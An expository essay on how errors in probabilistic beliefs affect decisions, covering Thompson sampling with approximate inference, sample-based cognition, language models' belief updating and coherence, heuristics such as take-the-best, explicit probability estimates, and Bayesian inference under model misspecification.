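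Chen and Li (2026) give this argument in *Probability Contracts* for an agent that can either answer a question or decline at a fixed cost. They point out that the limit falls to e when one of the two actions being compared is declining, because the value of declining doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. The factory operator faces this kind of choice, because stopping the machine always costs $200. Running it costs up to $1,000, so she can lose at most e × $1,000. After one alarm, the chance of a fault is 15.4%. If she thinks it is 21%, she stops the machine and loses $46 on average, close to her limit of $56. The earlier operator who put the chance at 90% lost the same $46, although her limit was $746.

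The guarantee is only as good as q, which may be the exact posterior from a bad prior.

### What makes small errors expensive

A small error matters only if it moves the agent's credence across a threshold between two actions. Near a threshold the two actions are almost equally good, so the loss is usually small, and the average loss is even lower than the limit suggests. Suppose an agent meets every threshold t between 0 and 1 equally often, and its two possible mistakes carry losses of 1 − t and t, as in Schervish's result about scoring rules. An error of e changes its action in a fraction e of these decisions, and each change adds a loss between 0 and e, so the average loss is e²/2. That is 0.005 for an error of 0.10 and 0.00005 for an error of 0.01. An agent facing many ordinary decisions therefore has little reason to refine its credences beyond a certain point.

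When the stakes are high, even a small error can be expensive. Suppose a fault would destroy the whole factory, at a cost of $1,000,000, while stopping the machine still costs $200. The operator should now stop it if the chance of a fault is above 0.02%. If the chance is 0.1% but she thinks it is 0.01%, she runs the machine, and her error of less than a tenth of a percentage point costs $800 on average.

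An agent that makes the same mistake a thousand times loses a thousand times as much. The harm can be even worse if the agent's beliefs determine what evidence it sees next. Someone who wrongly believes that a restaurant is bad won't go there, and so won't find out that it is good.

### When beliefs choose the evidence

The standard mathematical model of this problem is a choice between slot machines with unknown average payouts. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a popular method for such problems, which programmers also use to recommend products and find short routes. In each round, the agent draws one random guess about the payouts from its posterior, plays the machine that is best under that guess, and updates on the result. If it thinks one machine pays 0.60 ± 0.05 and another 0.50 ± 0.10, the second machine will have the higher guessed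 payout about 19% of the time, which is also the agent's credence that the second machine is better. The agent therefore keeps trying a machine as long as it has a real chance of being the best, and gradually stops when the evidence is against it.

Regret here is the total payout lost by not playing the best machine in every round. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with N machines and T rounds, Thompson sampling's regret grows no faster than about √(NT ln T). Its average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero, whereas an agent with linear regret keeps losing a fixed amount per round.

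This result assumes that the agent draws from the exact posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proved that even a small constant error in an approximate posterior can make the agent's regret linear. The paper measured error with a family of divergences that includes KL divergence in both orders, and found that the agent can fail in a different way for each order.

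Suppose machine A is better than machine B, but the agent's prior gives a 90% probability to B being better. Playing B shows how well the casino's machines pay in general but not which one is better. An approximation leaves out the 10% of the posterior on which A is better and scales up the rest. Its divergence from the posterior, KL(approximation ‖ posterior), is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. An agent using this approximation always plays B, so it never learns anything that would change the 90%. Its error never rises above 0.105, yet in every round it loses the full difference between the machines' average payouts. An agent sampling from the exact posterior would have played A in about one round in ten at first and learned that A is better. If the prior had favoured B at 99%, the approximation's error would have been only 0.01.

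This is consistent with the limit of 2e. The approximation is always within 0.10 of the exact posterior in total variation distance, and playing B is a reasonable bet given the evidence the agent has. The limit compares the agent with an ideal agent that has seen the same evidence, so it leaves out the loss from never having looked at A. An agent with an exact posterior could also suffer this loss by getting stuck on B if it cared only about the next payout.

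Thompson sampling can also fail by continuing to play the worse machine forever. In this case, the approximation always takes about 1% of the probability that A is better and assigns it to B. Measured in the other order, as KL(posterior ‖ approximation), the error is at most about 0.01. The agent plays B in at least 1% of rounds, however much it learns, so its regret is linear. But if the machines' average payouts differ by 0.1, it loses only about 0.001 per round in the long run, a hundredth of what an agent stuck on B loses. Linear regret may therefore be too small to matter in practice.

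Phan and colleagues prove that a little random play can fix the worse failure. In round t the agent plays a random machine with a probability that shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that it never stops experimenting. A probability of 1/t is enough, and it makes the agent play at random only about 14 times in a million rounds on average. The agent eventually gathers enough evidence to show which machine is best, and the posterior concentrates on that answer. An approximation with a bounded KL(approximation ‖ posterior) must concentrate there too, because it cannot keep much probability where the posterior has almost none. Regret then grows more slowly than linearly, even if the bound on the error is large. The remedy suits variational inference, which minimizes the divergence in this order. However, the theorem concerns the very long run. In only a thousand rounds, the agent would play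 at random about seven times on average, which may be too few to help. The remedy also doesn't help the agent that keeps trying B, because random play only provides evidence, which that agent already has.

Phan and colleagues tested this on 50 machines over 3,000 rounds, with mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models. Random plays reduced the regret of both. A control experiment suggests that the two methods had failed mainly because they collected the wrong evidence, which would explain why random plays helped. Both did much better when they worked from evidence that exact Thompson sampling had gathered, and exact sampling did about as badly as they had when it was given the evidence they had gathered.

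The theorems describe what *can* go wrong when error is bounded, but approximate Thompson sampling often works well in practice, and later work has narrowed the gap between theory and practice. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) studies a related method that plays the machine with the highest posterior quantile, meaning the one that would pay most on a fairly optimistic view. In *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) study choices whose payouts depend on known features, as in a recommendation system. They prove that regret grows at its normal rate, though with a larger constant, if two different divergences are bounded. Bounding only one is not enough, perhaps for a reason that appears in the slot machine example. The approximation that leaves out A has an infinite divergence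 in the other order, and so, in the long run, does the one that never gives up on B. A designer who reports a single measure of error may therefore have ruled out only one of these failures.

### One sample may be enough

Psychologists have reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that very crude approximations are often nearly optimal. In experiments, groups of people often match a Bayesian model much better than individuals do. When researchers asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the median of the posterior, but the answers were about as spread out as the posterior. Each person seemed to have based their answer on one or a few samples from the posterior.

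Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask in *One and Done?* how much worse such people do than an ideal agent. In a choice between two options, suppose the posterior gives a 70% chance that the first is correct. The ideal agent always picks it and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample picks the first option 70% of the time and the second 30%, so it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This 12-point gap is nearly the largest possible. The gap is small when the chance is close to 50%, because even the ideal agent does little better than guess, and when it is close to 100%, because the first sample almost always gives the right answer.

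More samples help, but they take time. Suppose that acting takes two seconds, drawing a sample takes 0.4 seconds, and the agent gains a point for each correct choice and loses one for each mistake. If every posterior probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the averages are:

| Samples per decision | Correct | Decisions per minute | Net points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | 0 |
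| 1 | 67% | 25 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 19 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 71% | 15 | 6.4 |
| 101 | 75% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement in accuracy. According to Vul and colleagues, taking one sample is the best policy with these payoffs whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They consider a ratio near 10 realistic for most psychology experiments. They also found that people seem to think harder when they can gain more by choosing better. Across 25 published experiments, the effective number of samples behind people's choices rose with this potential gain, with a correlation of 0.61.

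Thompson sampling also bases each action on a single sample, so this result differs from Phan and colleagues' theorem in where the samples come from, not in how many there are. Vul and colleagues assume that each sample is an exact, independent draw from the correct posterior, so the agent's mistakes vary at random and each option with a real chance of being best is sometimes picked. An agent that samples from a distorted posterior makes the same mistake every time. Drawing even one exact sample can also be slow. The MCMC chain that weighed the machine parts took about 20 rounds before its starting point stopped affecting its samples, and a hard problem may take far more. So the result shows that a few samples can be enough when they come from the correct posterior, but it doesn't cover samples from the wrong distribution.

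High stakes are a problem here too. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, a player who imagines a single outcome before pulling the trigger misses the fatal one 83% of the time, and a player who imagines five misses it 40% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself by sampling high-stakes situations more often than their probability warrants. They think this may be connected to people's tendency to overestimate how often dramatic events happen. If so, a habit that improves people's decisions may also make their credences less accurate.

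### What bad updating costs language models

Filbry and colleagues measured how language models' errors in updating affect their performance when they use their beliefs to choose what evidence to seek. They tested this with their invented protein sciences and with the game of 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. At each step the model chose an experiment or a question, saw the result and revised its probabilities. In a separate run, an ideal Bayesian agent did the same, always choosing the option it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. With eight equally likely proteins, for example, a yes-or-no test that divides them four and four removes one of the three bits of uncertainty. An agent that has wrongly ruled out half of the proteins will look for a test that divides the other half, and may learn nothing useful.

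Each agent's score was the probability it gave to the true answer, averaged over 40 runs of each game. Without reasoning, all five models ended at least 30 percentage points behind the ideal agent in both games, and the weaker ones scored close to zero in 20 Questions. The three models that supported reasoning did much better with it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent on the simpler protein task. On the version without a formula for the posterior, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well behind the ideal agent when it could only reason, but matched it when it could also run Python.

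The damage to decisions is smaller than the 30 points suggest, at least for the stronger models. A model that gives the right protein a probability of 0.64 when it should be 0.97 loses over 30 points on this measure, but it would still name the right protein. Filbry and colleagues publish the full posteriors for two examples, so we can separate the error in the probabilities from the harm to decisions. The last column shows how much lower the chance of a correct answer would be if the model had to name a protein immediately.

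| Model and conditions | Total variation distance from the exact posterior | Loss from guessing now |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, simpler task | 0.32 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, harder task | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Same, told not to simulate | 0.42 | 0 |
| Same, with Python | 0.02 | 0 |

In the second row, Gemini relied on its imaginary simulation and put 85% on a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Guessing that protein immediately would have lowered its chance of being right by only 10 percentage points, because the best available guess had just a 36% chance. In the third row, an immediate guess would have been as likely to be right as the best available one, but the model had given zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities totaled 42%. If it used that posterior as its next prior, no later experiment could raise them above zero. This error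 is therefore tolerable only if the agent is about to stop experimenting.

Filbry and colleagues also test whether models still need an external program to manage their beliefs. They rebuilt BED-LLM, a system for 20 Questions that uses the model only for narrow judgments, such as how likely the answer to a question is to be "yes" for a given animal, and does the remaining calculations itself. Three recent reasoning models did about as well when prompted to carry out the whole procedure in their own reasoning. For models like these, the program no longer helps much in this game, where everything the model has learned is in its context.

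Models break the rules of probability more often when they answer related questions in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues tested three models for Dutch books with 30 sets of forecasting questions. They checked three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a larger change should be no more likely than a smaller one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. When each question had its own conversation, models failed more than half of the tests for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B failed one in 30. These rates count every violation, however small.

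The inconsistencies between conversations can still affect decisions. Gemini put the chance of Nvidia's share price closing below $150 during 2026 at 80%, and the chance of it closing below $140 at 90%. An investor who would sell if a fall below $150 were more than 85% likely would keep the shares after the first answer and sell them after the second. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs and carry it from one conversation to the next. This would remove such contradictions, and people could inspect the record.

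### Better probabilities, worse decisions

Chen and Li measured decision regret directly, on 1,000 small problems with exact answers. Each problem describes a few kinds of object, the number of each, and usually some evidence about which one someone has picked. The model gives probabilities, and a simple program uses them to decide whether to answer or defer. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and 0.10 for deferring, so the program answers only if some option has a probability of at least 0.90.

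In one problem, the correct probability of an event was 0.694. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for use in decisions, gave 0.84 when asked about the event directly and 0.97 when asked to choose between the event and its negation. Acting on 0.84 means deferring, which is correct and has a loss of 0.10. Acting on 0.97 means answering, which has an expected loss of 0.306. Switching between the two questions changed Jev's action in 33% of the 1,000 problems.

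The table covers the main task, in which the models gave probabilities for every category of object. Kev is an open model built for decisions. The error is the average total variation distance between a model's probabilities and the exact posterior.

| Model | Error | Deferred | Average cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.235 | 96% | 0.109 | 0.019 |
| Jev-1.13.0 | 0.268 | 82% | 0.134 | 0.044 |
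| Qwen3.5-4B, post-trained | 0.320 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 0.374 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The two least accurate models had the lowest regret because they were never confident enough to answer. The exact posterior justified answering in only 119 of the 1,000 problems, so always deferring was almost the best policy. The more accurate models had higher regret because they were overconfident on the few occasions when they answered. The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for deferring. When Chen and Li raised the penalty to 0.40, Kev did slightly better than an agent that always defers.

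A forecast with a better proper score can also lead to a worse decision. Averaging Jev's two reports gives 0.905, which has an expected squared error of 0.045, compared with 0.049 for choosing one of the reports at random. But 0.905 is just above the threshold, so the program answers, with an expected loss of 0.306, compared with 0.203 for the random choice. As with Schervish's thresholds, a better Brier score guarantees a lower loss only on average, here over deferral penalties from 0 to ½, and not at the particular penalty an agent faces. Over all 1,000 problems, averaging was usually an improvement. It did worse than a random choice in three of 20 combinations of model and deferral penalty, and in those three, always deferring would have been better than either.

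These models are small and the problems are artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model's errors would change its actions. In a follow-up, Chen and Li let Qwen think before it answered, but they got only 12 to 15 usable problems for each type of question. Thinking made Qwen's probabilities more accurate. When the penalty for deferring was 0.10, thinking also made Qwen confident enough to answer every time, and its losses rose. Its losses fell when the penalty was 0.40.

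## Simple rules, explicit numbers and the price of coherence

The two models with the lowest regret in Chen and Li's test always deferred, a policy that requires no probabilities. Some psychologists think people often do best with rules about as simple as this, which they call heuristics. A heuristic reaches an answer quickly by ignoring most of the available information. These psychologists think heuristics can be more accurate than Bayesian reasoning, even for someone with unlimited time.

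### Take the best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a heuristic called "take the best" on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It has four steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, think of the most reliable cue to a city's size.
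3. If the cue is positive for one city and not for the other, choose the first and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most reliable cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's reliability, or validity, is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between two cities. Among the 83 German cities with over 100,000 people, having a soccer team in the top league has a validity of 87%, and having hosted an exposition has a validity of 91%. Someone who uses this rule never weighs cues against each other, so unless one of the cities is the national capital, she will pick an exposition city over a state capital with a soccer team and a university.

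Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and compared take the best with five methods that combine all the cues. These ranged from tallying, which counts the positive cues for each city, to multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight. Take the best was at least as accurate as all of them. Its accuracy was highest, at about 77%, when the simulated people had *not* heard of every city. Large cities tend to be better known, and in a survey of Chicago students, the cities they recognized were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, recognizes exactly one city in about half of all pairs. If she picks that city as the larger and guesses on the other pairs, she gets 80% of the first group right and half of the rest, or 65% overall. Someone who has heard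 of every city but knows nothing else has to guess on every pair, and gets about 50% right.

A harder test is to learn from some cases and predict others. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews such tests on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two high schools has the higher dropout rate. Take the best used 2.4 cues on average, while regression and tallying used 7.7. It predicted new cases most accurately, and regression did so least accurately despite fitting the known cases best. In the city task, take the best also beat two programs that build decision trees and one that looks up the most similar known case, however many cities they learned from. An earlier comparison had found that take the best did worse than its rivals in large samples, but it had tested the programs partly on the cities they had learned from, which favours methods that memorize.

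### Why ignoring information can help

The explanation comes from statistics. Imagine giving a method many different samples of data from the same source. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Its expected squared error on new cases is

error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is whatever no method could predict. A flexible method can have no bias and still predict badly, because it also fits the accidents of each sample. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's examples, the temperature in an imaginary town follows a cubic curve over the year, and a forecaster sees 30 noisy readings. A polynomial of degree 10 can match the true curve exactly and a quadratic can't, but the quadratic predicts better.

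Suppose a factory has many pairs of production lines. The true difference in output within a pair is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2 units a day. A week's records measure the difference with a standard error of 4. A manager who ignores the records and assumes that both lines are equal has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias, while one who believes a week's records has an average squared error of 16, all of it variance. With 16 weeks of records, the second manager's average squared error falls to 1, which is lower than the first manager's.

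Investors face this problem on a larger scale. In theory, they should divide their money according to each asset's expected return and how the assets' returns move together, but they have to estimate these from past prices. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 ways of doing this, some of them Bayesian, with splitting the money equally among all the assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split across seven datasets. They calculated that, for returns like those of the US stock market, the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

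Heuristics can also lose, and it is hard to tell in advance where. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the take-the-best heuristic with a version that accounts for the overlap between cues when ordering them. Take-the-best did worse in an artificial world with unrelated cues, where mathematicians had proved it unbiased, and better in one where every cue was as closely tied to the answer as possible. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore describe every method of prediction as a bet on what the world is like.

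### The price of coherence

None of these results shows that incoherence is useful. Tallying gives each city a score, so its rankings can't contradict each other, and take-the-best never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A except by guessing. People who use these rules leave out evidence that an ideal agent would use, but that is a failure to conditionalize on everything they know rather than incoherence. A case against aiming at coherence needs examples in which the better procedure gives inconsistent answers.

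The philosopher David Thorstad offers some in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. One concerns a shopper choosing among three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A shopper who always buys the cheapest car is consistent, but she ends up with a one-star car to save $800. A more sensible rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and choose the safer car. With this rule she prefers car A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first car is safer and costs less than $1,000 more. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a circle. A dealer who charged $10 to change an order could move her from C to B to A and back to C, and keep $30.

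Few dealers know their customers' rules that well, so the circle may never cost her anything. But she doesn't have to choose between the circle and the one-star car. If she values each star at $500 and subtracts that from the price, the adjusted prices are $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300. She buys A, and her preferences are consistent. With two features, this takes hardly any more effort. With dozens, it might take far too much, and Thorstad reasonably points out that people often can't consider everything.

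His version for beliefs is less convincing. Someone judging two cities could wait until one leads by two cues, instead of stopping at the first cue that distinguishes them. This makes circular rankings possible. Thorstad expects the two-cue rule to be more accurate, because requiring an ever larger lead eventually turns it into tallying, which often does about as well as regression. But in Gigerenzer and Brighton's 20 data sets, take the best was more accurate than tallying on average. Requiring a lead of two might still be more accurate than either, but this would have to be tested.

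Thorstad also gives two more general arguments. No heuristic works everywhere, so a sensible person has several, and they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a shopper compares two cereals carefully, picks the muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. Over the months, the muesli boxes shrink and their price goes up. When she next compares the cereals, she switches to the granola, although neither has changed since last week, when she preferred the muesli. Another shopper always uses one quick rule, buying the cereal of the highest quality. She never contradicts herself, but she keeps buying the muesli even after the boxes have become tiny and expensive.

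The other argument is that complex minds have more ways to be inconsistent. They know more than they can use at once, so they have to choose which information to consult and how hard to think, and they choose differently on different occasions. This would explain why researchers find more incoherence in people than in other animals, and no credible cases in plants, since a plant such as a pea has so little to keep consistent.

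These arguments appear to conflict with the theorem that moving toward the nearest coherent credences makes an agent more accurate whatever happens. Thorstad replies that the theorem compares sets of credences and ignores how an agent arrives at them. To become more coherent, she has to change how she thinks, possibly for the worse. This is a good reply, and it fits the experiment in which GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly coherent without rereading the evidence and became less accurate. But an agent can also keep her procedure and repair the results afterwards by moving them to the nearest coherent credences, which takes almost no effort when there are only a few. So the tradeoff is most serious where repair takes a lot of effort or where, as with the cereals, the inconsistency is across time.

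Effort matters in all of these cases. The cereal shopper would be more consistent and better fed if she compared the boxes every week. Thorstad shows that, for a fixed amount of thinking, the procedure with the best results need not be the most coherent one. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023), he argues that this should change how we judge people who break the probability axioms in laboratory experiments. A good procedure may occasionally produce contradictions, and avoiding them might require a procedure that wastes effort. To show that a heuristic is irrational, critics would have to show that it often fails in the situations where people use it.

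### Is a good heuristic Bayesian after all?

A Bayesian can reply that heuristics succeed because they contain a good prior. The factory manager can be used to test this. If she treats the true difference between two lines as a draw from a bell curve around zero, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the measured difference by

k = τ² / (τ² + 16),

where τ is the standard deviation of her prior and 16 is the variance of the week's records.

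| What she does | Multiplier | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the lines are equal (τ = 0) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Uses the correct prior (τ = 2) | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Uses a prior that is too wide (τ = 8) | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Believes the records (τ infinite) | 1 | 16.0 |

The heuristic is the Bayesian answer for someone who is certain that the lines are equal. It does well because the lines are nearly equal, but the correct prior does slightly better. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) similarly proved that tallying and take the best are the limits of certain Bayesian methods as their priors become infinitely strong. In their simulations, less extreme priors did better than both the heuristics and ordinary regression.

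So the reply is correct for these heuristics. It implies that a method between the heuristic and regression should do best, and that the heuristic should fall behind as data accumulate, because evidence cannot change a prior held with certainty. It also suggests why TabPFN, the transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, predicts well from small tables despite being very flexible. Its training gave it a prior, which keeps its variance down.

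However, the prior in this reply describes how the rule behaves, not what a sensible manager believes, since nobody should be certain that two production lines are equal. The reply also offers little help to someone deciding how to reason. The table's third manager has a prior and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, yet her error is more than twice that of a manager who ignores the data. In this example, being Bayesian helps only if she guesses τ to be less than about 3.3. The reply therefore preserves probability theory as a standard, and partly as an explanation, but a person who tries to reason more like an ideal agent may still do worse. It also doesn't extend to the car shopper, since no prior and set of values would make an ideal agent strictly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

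### When to write probabilities down

If explicit Bayesian reasoning sometimes does worse than a rule of thumb, people need to know when it is worth the trouble. Karnofsky thinks it worked well in the COVID-19 pandemic, which was too new for ordinary rules of thumb. Early in 2021, for example, he estimated that an evening indoors with two friends carried a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the disease, and that catching it would be as bad as losing 80 days of life. The expected loss was therefore about an hour of life, and he could consider whether the evening was worth that.

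To find a credence he has no data for, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. He certainly wouldn't pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell one for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%. Even a range like this helps in an argument. When two politicians argue about a spending bill, listeners often can't tell whether they disagree about what it will do or about what matters. If both stated their probabilities and their values separately, listeners could tell, and people could later check whose predictions came true. He adds that most people start out badly overconfident but become calibrated fairly quickly with practice.

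Karnofsky also acknowledges drawbacks. Suppose a manager proposes that an employee should have two bosses, and supports the idea with a list of probabilities and benefits. A colleague objects only that successful organizations rarely do this, so something will probably go wrong. She is easy to ignore because she makes no specific prediction, though custom may reflect a lot of experience. Another problem is what he calls "modesty probabilities". People say that something has a 1% chance when they actually think it almost impossible, because a lower number would seem arrogant. If the stakes are large enough, that 1% determines the decision. He thinks the method has a solid theoretical basis but a limited track record, and he still enthusiastically advocates experimenting with it.

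*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a reply to Karnofsky, discusses what has to be in place before explicit numbers are useful. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck does well to calculate the chance that her opponent has a better hand, but someone who has never seen a card game should start by asking what the rules are. People have to divide their time between listing the possibilities and weighing them, whereas an ideal agent has a complete list from the start. The essay quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who says that somebody with 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west should wonder whether Mars moves, rather than subtract one from the other and lean slightly toward the east.

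The essay also borrows the theory of the second best from economics, which holds that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, satisfying the others may make things worse. This applies well to the manager with the wide prior, who follows Bayes' rule exactly but lacks the ideal agent's knowledge of how much production lines differ.

The essay's argument about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, is weaker. FTX had financed a charitable fund whose staff thought hard about the probability of global catastrophes, but hardly any of them foresaw the danger to the fund itself. The essay takes this as some evidence that they were considering the wrong possibilities. They may have been, but plenty of people who never use explicit probabilities missed the danger too. *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* points out that many of the drawbacks of writing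 numbers down also apply to the alternatives.

Vague words can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he thought they meant the odds were good.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018) measured how much information such language loses even when everybody understands it. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament on world politics. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score. Two categories correspond roughly to saying "we believe" or not, three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases such as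 "very likely".

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their penalties were so small before rounding. A forecast of 98% for something that happens has a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding it to 75%, the midpoint of the upper half of the scale, raises the penalty to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. On the median question, their losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. Most of the value of precision came from forecasts near 0% and 100%. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts near 50% to one of seven categories made them only about 2% worse.

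Rounding could even help forecasters as a whole. When Friedman and colleagues replaced forecasts between 0 and 14% with 7%, and did the same at the top of the scale, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%. Many people had been overconfident, and rounding made their worst mistakes less extreme.

The study therefore gives good reason to write "70%" instead of "likely", but little reason to spend long choosing between 70% and 72%. Even superforecasters' estimates, on average, lost no detectable accuracy when rounded into about 11 categories, which is close to rounding to the nearest 10%. A loss too small to detect can still add up over many forecasts. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference among people who forecast equally well.

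Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already given, so they didn't test whether people think better in numbers than in words. Every question also got a clear answer, on average 76 days after the forecast. A manager deciding whether to give someone two bosses has neither a clear question nor a date for checking the answer, and the colleague's vague warning may still be her best evidence.

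## When the hypotheses are wrong or the agent is part of the world

Most of the agents discussed so far that fell short of the ideal lacked time, data or a good prior. But an agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still end up worse off than before it saw any evidence.

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 25% or 80% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favour of 25% are

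(0.25 × 0.75)⁵⁰ / (0.80 × 0.20)⁵⁰ ≈ 2,800 to 1.

The agent initially gave heads a probability of 0.525, the average of the two figures, which was nearly right. It now gives heads a probability of 0.25, which makes the avoidable part of its expected Brier penalty a hundred times as large. If it bets at even odds by Kelly's rule, it stakes half its capital on tails every time, and in the long run its capital halves about every five bets.

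Misspecification occurs when none of the hypotheses an agent considers is true. It is common, because statistical models nearly always simplify, and it could also affect an AI system's hypotheses about what people want.

### Converging on the least bad hypothesis

The agent's confidence grows at a predictable rate. If the data come from a source P, each observation changes the log of the odds for hypothesis A over hypothesis B by an average of

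KL(P ‖ B) − KL(P ‖ A).

The fair coin's KL divergence is 0.208 bits from the 25% hypothesis and 0.322 bits from the 80% hypothesis. The difference of 0.114 bits per flip adds up to 11.4 bits over 100 flips, or odds of 2,800 to 1 in favor of the 25% hypothesis. With enough data, the posterior therefore settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if that divergence is large.

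*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of hypotheses, provided that one of them is closest and has a prior above zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for infinite families. It requires that the prior put enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the family not be too complex. More data usually makes a bad prior matter less, but as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, it generally doesn't fix a wrong model.

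If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. Suppose an agent is watching flips of a fair coin and starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses these two hypotheses. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the odds are about a million to one for 80%, and after 45 heads they are about a million to one for 20%. A split at least this uneven occurs 37% of the time, so the agent will often be almost certain of one of two equally bad hypotheses.

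Bayes' rule gives the agent one guarantee even if all its hypotheses are false. The agent's probability for a whole sequence of flips is at least w times the probability under any hypothesis with a prior of w. Its total log penalty can therefore exceed that hypothesis's by at most −log w, which here is one bit, however many flips there are. This guarantee is of little use when even the best hypothesis is poor, as 25% is here.

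### Giving the evidence less weight

Misspecification can also make an agent overconfident about an estimate that is otherwise sound. An engineer weighs a part 100 times and averages the readings. She believes the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, but it is actually 3 grams. Her posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, while her average typically misses by 0.3 grams. Her 95% intervals therefore contain the true weight only 49% of the time. More readings wouldn't improve this, because the intervals would shrink at the same rate as the errors.

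A common remedy is tempered updating, which raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × P(data | θ)^η.

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and it makes the engineer's intervals exactly right when η = 1/9. The neural networks with cold posteriors usually benefited from the opposite change, which sharpened the posterior. But as Jewson notes, a single rate can't in general correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model.

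Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where tempering also repairs the predictions themselves. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they picked a random x between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus noise. On tails, they recorded x = 0 and y = 0 exactly. The best prediction of y is therefore zero everywhere. Their Bayesian learner considered polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and assumed, wrongly, that the noise was equally large at every x. The flat line y = 0 was among its hypotheses, had substantial prior probability, and was closest to the truth in KL divergence. After 100 points, however, the learner's predictions followed a wavy curve and were poor. It did very well when it learned only from the noisy points, so adding points that lay exactly on the correct line made its predictions worse.

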